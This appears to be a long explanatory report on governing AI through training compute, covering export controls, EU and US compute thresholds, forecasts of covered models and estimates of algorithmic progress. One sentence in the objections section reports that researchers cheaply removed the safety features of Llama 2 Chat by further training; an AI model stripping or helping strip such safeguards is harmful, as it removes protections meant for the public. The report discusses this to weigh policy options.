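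The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and they are debatable. For example, data gets "medium" for excludability, which fits private datasets better than published ones.

Some researchers want to govern AI through compute because inspectors can count chips, just as they can count nuclear warheads. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, by contrast, argued in 2023 that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because warheads can be counted while AI is "conceptual".

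### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues propose three uses for these properties. The simplest is visibility, which means knowing who is training what. Many AI developers rent chips from cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The law could require these companies to check the identity of large customers and report very large jobs to a regulator. They already record how many chip-hours each customer uses for billing. From these records, the regulator could tell that someone was probably training a large model, but not what the model could do. If a model later caused harm, the regulator would know which provider to ask to shut it down.

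Allocation means influencing who gets compute, and when. One proposal is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments buy most of the leading AI chips at market price and then sell or lease them at a chosen pace. The reserve might review every six months whether safety measures were keeping up with AI. If they weren't, it could fill only half of each order and hold the rest until the next review. The reserve would probably raise the price of chips, and the chips it held would lose value as newer ones appeared. It would also let officials set the pace of an entire technical field, a power that Sastry and colleagues say society rarely gives to policymakers.

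Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. A regulator could fine a company, but it could also have manufacturers build a limit into their chips. Each chip would exchange data at full speed with a fixed number of approved chips and only slowly with any others. A small group of chips could still work together, but thousands could not efficiently train one large model. Sastry and colleagues call such hardware controls highly speculative, since nobody has shown that they would withstand tampering.

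### What the growth in compute adds and takes away

Growth in training compute has made some of this easier. The 25-megawatt cluster in the paper was large in early 2024, but Amazon's New Carlisle site has since reached about 1.1 gigawatts, over 40 times as much. Rising training costs, from about $2 million for GPT-3 to $500 million for Grok 4, also keep the number of developers small.

A steady trend also helps a regulator plan. Suppose that it wants safety tests ready before anyone trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, 20 times the compute of Grok 4. At 5-fold growth a year, the largest run would reach that level after:

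log 20 / log 5 ≈ 1.9 years

That would be around May 2027. Epoch AI's interval for growth runs from 4-fold to 6-fold a year, which would move the date to September 2027 at the low end or March 2027 at the high end. A developer could still get there earlier by taking chips away from its other work.

But growth also makes any fixed amount of training compute ordinary within a few years. GPT-4 used more than 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed 33 models that had probably exceeded that amount. A given amount of compute also gets cheaper. If hardware performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, a training run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $70 million in 2030, and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to match Grok 4's abilities.

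Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing limits at least once a year, although the largest training run can grow fivefold between reviews. They expect a few developers to keep control of the most capable models as long as more compute keeps producing better ones. This concentration helps only if the danger comes from having the most capable models. If a particular capability is dangerous in itself, more people will be able to afford it every year. For that case, they suggest building defences, such as better cybersecurity, on the large clusters that governments can control, before smaller developers catch up.

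### US export controls

Export controls are the best-known attempt to allocate compute. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. It also restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment and software. BIS updated the rules a year later. The controls define the restricted chips by performance limits and are aimed at data centres, not gaming.

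The 2023 rule also covered exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not make clear whether this included renting out the chips' computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). So Chinese companies could apparently rent chips in Southeast Asia that they couldn't buy. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which cites Nikkei Asia.

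BIS issued a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 35% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, which is enough for small projects but not for a frontier run.

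Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes how the rule works. Linked data centres count as one. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knows it needs a licence. Operators that already serve the restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences now, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader system of worldwide controls from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

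The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The United States is tightening its rules on renting chips but has loosened those on buying them. It lets Nvidia sell the older H200 and H20 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, Mahadik (2026) reports in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*. But in April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had not sold any H200s there because the Chinese government had blocked the purchases, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. China's own policy therefore causes some of its chip shortage.

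### Have the controls limited Chinese training runs?

The controls on chipmaking equipment have probably had the most lasting effect. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, they make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale frontier training requires. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* makes a similar case for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need for efficient training. Chinese chips also have weaker software, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

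The controls on the chips themselves have been easier to get around. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). More recent evidence suggests that Chinese developers also have access to Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China.

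A finished AI model can contain evidence of the hardware its developer used. Developers fill a model with random numbers before training, and traces of them survive in the finished model. The numbers depend partly on the chip that generated them, so researchers can test which hardware reproduces the traces. In November 2026, the research group Unemployment Labs published the results of such tests in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell chips. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

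The traces identify the chips that generated the starting numbers. Those chips were probably but not certainly the ones used for training. The traces also don't prove that anyone broke the law, because the companies could have rented the chips in a country such as Malaysia, where Nvidia was allowed to sell them.

Even with Blackwell chips, the Chinese runs were probably small by American standards. Unemployment Labs estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of these chips for two to three months, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. It put the cost of some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million, or about $70,000 per chip, which implies roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and achieves 35% utilisation, such a cluster would perform about 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that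 time. That is close to GPT-4's training compute and 3 to 6% of Grok 4's. Training with 8-bit numbers could double the cluster's total.

The gap in performance is smaller. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Eye on China reports that DeepSeek's V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on competitive coding tests. But public models may understate the American lead. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has warned that the gap may be widening, because US companies keep their strongest models closed.

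Nobody knows how large the Chinese runs would have been without the controls. Money also limits their size. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The controls have probably made Chinese runs smaller and more expensive but haven't kept Chinese models far behind.

Critics also argue that the controls push Chinese companies to innovate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. That matters for China's future chip supply, but patents don't measure how much compute its developers can use today. Sastry and colleagues see a long-term risk that China will build a separate supply chain, which would reduce US influence over it.

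### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that scale is the source of the danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans though it used less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, and a similar model trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen. Changing a model after training can also be very cheap. With $200 and one GPU, researchers removed the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had made available for download. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute can't reliably prevent such misuse. They recommend these controls for risks from a small number of very large general-purpose models, and other policies for the rest.

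The critics Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard worry about concentrated power. Licences for large training runs could protect established companies from competitors, and those companies could gain influence over the regulator. An oppressive government could use control over compute against its opponents. Sastry and colleagues take these risks seriously and recommend legal limits on what a regulator can demand, and safeguards such as public consultation before new rules. Governments may not follow this advice. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), BIS imposed its November 2026 rule without prior notice or comment and is collecting comments only now that the rule is in force.

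Monitoring also threatens privacy, because records of what people compute can reveal personal information or trade secrets. A regulator that collected such records from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exclude consumer devices and small-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The exclusion protects most people's privacy as long as large-scale training needs specialised chips. If developers learned to train large models on many linked gaming chips, regulators would have to monitor far more people or give up some control.

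Similar concerns apply to academic and open research. Sastry and colleagues reply that rules for runs above 10^26 FLOP would affect only large companies, since renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. Their calculation is for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 10^26 FLOP would cost about $500 million, which strengthens their point. But as compute gets cheaper, the rules could affect smaller groups too, unless governments raise the limit. Developers of open models also can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator worried about misuse would have to act before its release.

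### Public compute for researchers

The growth in training compute can also be a reason to give researchers more resources. In its 2019 addendum, OpenAI suggested that policymakers consider increasing funding for academic AI research, because some of it was using more compute and so becoming more expensive. Several governments have since invested in computing power for researchers through programs such as the US National AI Research Resource, the UK's AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC.

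Sastry and colleagues support broader access to compute partly because the shortage at universities has encouraged professors to move to industry. This leaves fewer people to train students, do research with no commercial use and check companies' claims. A government can broaden access by building its own computers or by paying for researchers to use commercial cloud services. Cloud services are quicker to set up, but paying for them can strengthen the companies that already dominate the market.

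Public funding is unlikely to keep universities at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the largest models has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, so a programme that could pay for the largest run this year would need at least 2.4 times as much money next year. The same money could support many smaller projects. Sastry and colleagues suggest prioritising research that reduces risks, such as AI safety or cyberdefence, and note that researchers also need the skills to use the extra compute.

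## How do laws use compute thresholds, and how many models will they catch?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties or a ban. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use one to identify the AI models whose developers must assess and report risks. The US government has withdrawn two federal rules that also had thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
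|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (a guideline) | documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | transparency and incident reports, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | in force since January 2026 |
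| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26, and $500 million in revenue | safety framework, incident reports | takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | reports to the federal government | revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | export controls on the trained model | never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 |

Compute alone can't show that a model is dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends using a threshold only to filter for models that deserve a closer look.

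### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which are models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily measure such capabilities before a model exists, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*).

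The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties apply to any company that offers the model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the presumption works. Developers should estimate a model's compute before they begin the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they arrived at it. If it doesn't, they must keep tracking the total, because later training may push the model over the threshold.

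A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast test scores. Safety measures don't count, because in the Commission's view they reduce a model's risk without changing its class. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

The rebuttal matters more over time because the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise, while the threshold in the Act stays the same until someone amends it. A new model with GPT-4's training compute would be over the threshold today but would have used less than a twentieth of Grok 4's compute, so its developer would have a reasonable case for an exemption. However, the Act allows such exemptions only "exceptionally", and if dozens of developers asked for one, the Commission would have to examine each model's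 capabilities, which the presumption was meant to avoid.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Its Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. A threshold that misses some dangerous models therefore does less harm in the EU than it would under a law without this power.

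The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

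### General-purpose models and modified models

The Commission's guidelines set the compute threshold for a "general-purpose" model at 10^23 FLOP, a figure the Act itself does not give. The model must also be able to generate text, speech, images or video. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

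The figure comes from a remark in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. By the rule of six, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission also estimated the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, and got values from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different threshold in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that the small research models among its examples were unrepresentative.

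The 10^23 FLOP threshold is low. GPT-3 was trained with about three times as much compute in 2020. The Commission therefore treats the threshold as an indication that a model is general-purpose, which the model's actual abilities can override. A model that can only transcribe speech or only play chess is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

Many companies build products by training an existing model further. Under the European Commission's rule, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. A company that modified a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would need about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the threshold, more than most developers have ever used for a whole model.

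If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For our Grok-sized model, that is a fiftieth of the normal limit. Customers of a developer that doesn't disclose enough to estimate training compute could therefore become legally responsible for the models they adapt after using less compute.

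SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount for modifications instead. Fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new regulated model, however large the original was. A fixed amount is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing how the original was trained. But the same amount of extra training takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit is stricter on those who modify large models, which is why the Commission chose a fraction.

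### Thresholds in US state law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model must publish a transparency report before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

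New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow California's definitions, uses the same compute and revenue figures. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's revenue condition makes a developer's duties depend less on compute. As hardware gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to train models with 10^26 FLOP, but they will not face the full set of duties until their revenue is high enough. This also leaves a gap, because a well-funded start-up with few customers could train one of the largest models in the world and still avoid the full set of duties.

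### Why the EU and US figures differed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, issued before the EU had finished its law, was the first rule anywhere to use a compute threshold. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

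The US order's general threshold was meant for models that did not exist yet. But Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the EU's was relevant immediately. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study of the same name for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, think the EU wanted to cover the most advanced models of the time. GPT-4's training compute was about twice the EU threshold.

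No released model is known to have exceeded the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP while it was in force. President Trump revoked the executive order that set it when he took office in January 2025, and Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month. The AI Diffusion Rule used the same threshold to define the models whose export it would control.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out what the difference meant in money while both rules were new. In Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he assumed that a developer rents H100 chips for $2 an hour, trains with 8-bit numbers and achieves 40% utilisation:

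10^26 FLOP / (2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 35 million chip-hours ≈ $69 million

Clark added 50% for failures and bugs, bringing the estimated cost to about $104 million for 10^26 FLOP and $10.4 million for 10^25 FLOP. Both costs double with 16-bit numbers. He wrote that few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected.

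He was probably right about systems. Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP rose from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later, and to 33 by mid-2025. There is less evidence on companies, because a few large developers release many of these models.

### What developers have to count

The EU's figure is "cumulative", so it covers more than the final training run. According to the Act's preamble, it includes the compute used for everything meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A developer that merges several models, or starts from the parameters of an existing one, has to add the compute that went into each of them.

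The Commission's guidelines also say what developers may leave out:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- experiments that only taught the researchers something;
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly available.

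Private synthetic data does count, including any that the developer throws away. This can make a big difference. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all written by a larger model with 100 billion parameters. Training takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing the text takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

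The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold. But if the developer generates ten times as much text and keeps only the best tenth, generating the text takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and this small model counts as a possible systemic risk. If someone else had already published the same text, the total would be 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The model is much the same in all three cases, but its cumulative compute differs by a factor of more than 30.

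The exclusion for parent models can lower the compute counted for a model. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, train a smaller one from its outputs, and release only the smaller one without counting that 10^26. The large model would need its own notification only if the developer "placed it on the market". The Commission reads this phrase broadly, to include internal use that is essential to a service for customers.

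Erben and colleagues expect such problems to continue. They recommend counting all compute that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions, but warn that any definition will encourage developers to find training methods that technically comply with it. New methods can appear in less than a year. They say their own advice would probably have been different if they had written it a year earlier, before the first reasoning models.

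Under the guidelines, an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training reaches the threshold in about half the chip-hours. The EU refers only to floating-point operations, while the US order and California include integer ones. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to say just "operations", which would prevent disputes about training with integers.

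Developers may use either the hardware method or the counting method, and their estimate must be accurate to within 30%. At 5-fold growth a year, the largest run grows by 30% in about two months, so the margin hardly affects which generation of models the law covers, though it can matter for a single model near the threshold. The law's reliance on developers' own figures is a bigger weakness. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking them.

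### How many models will be covered?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each fixed threshold will cover as training compute grows. They started from the world's supply of compute and worked down to individual models:

1. They assumed that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast and the 6.3-fold growth they found in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. They gave the lower figure three times the weight.
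2. They assigned 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
3. They assumed that the largest run of each year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes as in past years, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

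They ran this simulation 1,000 times. The table shows the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

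So far the forecast looks reasonable. Epoch AI counted 33 models in mid-2025, about nine more than at the end of 2024. The same pace would have given about 42 by the end of 2025, close to the forecast's median of 45. Nobody can check the 2026 figure this way because developers have published so little about their recent models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months, which would fit the forecast.

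Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. They see this as considerable evidence for the forecast. I would be more cautious, [removed]

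## How well does training compute indicate what a model can do?

Compute thresholds only make sense if models trained with more compute can usually do more, which is true across models of very different sizes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability scale. They built the scale without any information about compute, but capability still rose by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training compute.

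To estimate how many, they looked at three generations of Llama, Meta's downloadable language models. Models within a generation share the same methods and data, so the differences in their scores come mostly from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute:

0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 points for ten times the compute

The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold increase in compute was worth about eight months of progress.

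Compute is a much poorer guide to which of two large models is better. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on this scale and Grok 4 scores 2.51, although GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Models trained with the same amount of compute in different years can also differ greatly in ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

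The slope from the Llama models gives a rough estimate of how much compute contributed to OpenAI's progress. GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 points above GPT-4. Judging by its hardware, it used about 4 to 19 times as much compute, which would account for 0.24 to 0.50 points, or between half and all of the gain. GPT-5 scores 1.05 points above GPT-4 with about five times the compute, which would account for 0.26 points, a quarter of the gain. The rest came from better methods and data, and from the extra compute GPT-5 uses when it answers.

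### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Despite the name, most estimates also include the effect of better training data.

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and find the smallest training run that reaches it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained 15 popular image-recognition models and found that matching AlexNet took about 10^16 FLOP in 2019, 44 times less than in 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to add little. But new methods get nearly all the credit for reaching a hard target, because old ones might need an enormous amount of compute to do it.

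Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a formula to over 200 evaluations of language models instead. They started from a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss ≈ A / N^α + B / D^β

They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the model's publication date, so that a newer model counts as if it had more parameters and data than it has. With this adjustment, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell roughly 3-fold a year. The interval for the halving time is wide, from two to 22 months.

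From 2014 to 2023, this compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, while compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for a little under 60% of the combined growth. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

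Other estimates offer some support for this result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but one is a guess by Dario Amodei and another is based on the falling price of using models, not on training.

### Why recent estimates range from 6-fold to 60-fold

Two studies from December 2025 found faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues used their capability scale and a simple formula:

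capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the slope from the Llama models (0.168), and b measures how good a model's methods and data are. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The plausible range is 1 to 50, mainly because the slope comes from only twelve models. The slope from Llama 2 gives 4, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20. A flatter slope means compute helps less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to methods.

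The other study is Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the risks of advanced AI. Scher used the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he tracked the smallest training run that had reached it so far. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold a year in his weighted average.

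Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to know how much improved methods help the most advanced models, whereas Scher measured how fast other developers catch up once one has reached a given level. Catching up is easier, because developers can train on the output of existing models. Scher included models trained this way, while Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude them. When Ho, Denain and colleagues measured catching up directly in an appendix, their results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of 10-fold.

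Scher's method is also sensitive to unusual models. His line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, and about a week after Grok 3's release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less compute. The line therefore falls about 30,000-fold a year, although methods did not improve that much in a week. Without this line, his weighted average would be about 25-fold instead of 60-fold.

In the comments on Scher's post, a reader objected that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The median is therefore the better figure to use. Scher and the reader ended up with fairly similar estimates. Scher expected that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year after its release would take about 20 times less compute, and the reader expected about 13 times less.

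| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | about 3× (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | the most capable models | about 6× (1 to 50) |
| Scher, median | catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× |
| Scher, weighted average | catching up, 2023 to 2025 | about 60× |
| Scher, overall judgement | catching up | 20× (2 to 200) |
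| Epoch AI, best guess | all training, including post-training | about 10× (2 to 50) |

Epoch AI's guess comes from Ho's review of these and other estimates. He warns that it might change depending on the day.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

A single annual rate would be misleading if new methods help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. Most improvements since 2017 gave small gains that were about the same at every size tested. Together with the switch to transformers, these improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate effects.

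The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the main type of language model before it, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical run for a notable model in 2023, gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better balance between parameters and training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold over ten years, less than the gain from better hardware.

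The rate of progress then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

A serious weakness of this evidence is that the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the trends extend over several orders of magnitude beyond the data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, had also looked for methods that improve with scale, and an appendix describes the contribution of such methods as negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by contrast, treats it as conclusively shown that progress has favoured large runs. Ho thinks scale matters but doesn't want to rely too much on one paper, and this more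 cautious view fits the evidence better.

Better data could explain much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both raised efficiency 15-fold over six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, well below the 3-fold a year found in 2024. Patel and Han suggest that many designs help only at larger scales, where they keep training stable. They also think careful data selection might matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost everything.

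### What 10^25 FLOP is worth two years later

If algorithmic progress continues at a steady rate, a model with the abilities that once took 10^25 FLOP will need much less compute two years later:

| Fall per year | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 3× | 10^25 / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 10^25 / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16× | 10^25 / 256 ≈ 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60× | 10^25 / 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10^21 |

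The last figure is about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute, which is hard to believe for a model close to GPT-4's level. Scher's own data suggest a slower fall at that level. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the Intelligence Index, and the compute needed to score at least 20 fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025. At that rate, the compute needed after two years would be about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. All of these figures are far below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so a model could match one that the law covered two years earlier without being presumed to pose such a risk.

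DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and less than a sixth of what GPT-4 used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a version from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index, three times GPT-4's score. Twelve weeks earlier, Grok 4 had become the first model in Scher's data to pass 65, with about 130 times as much compute.

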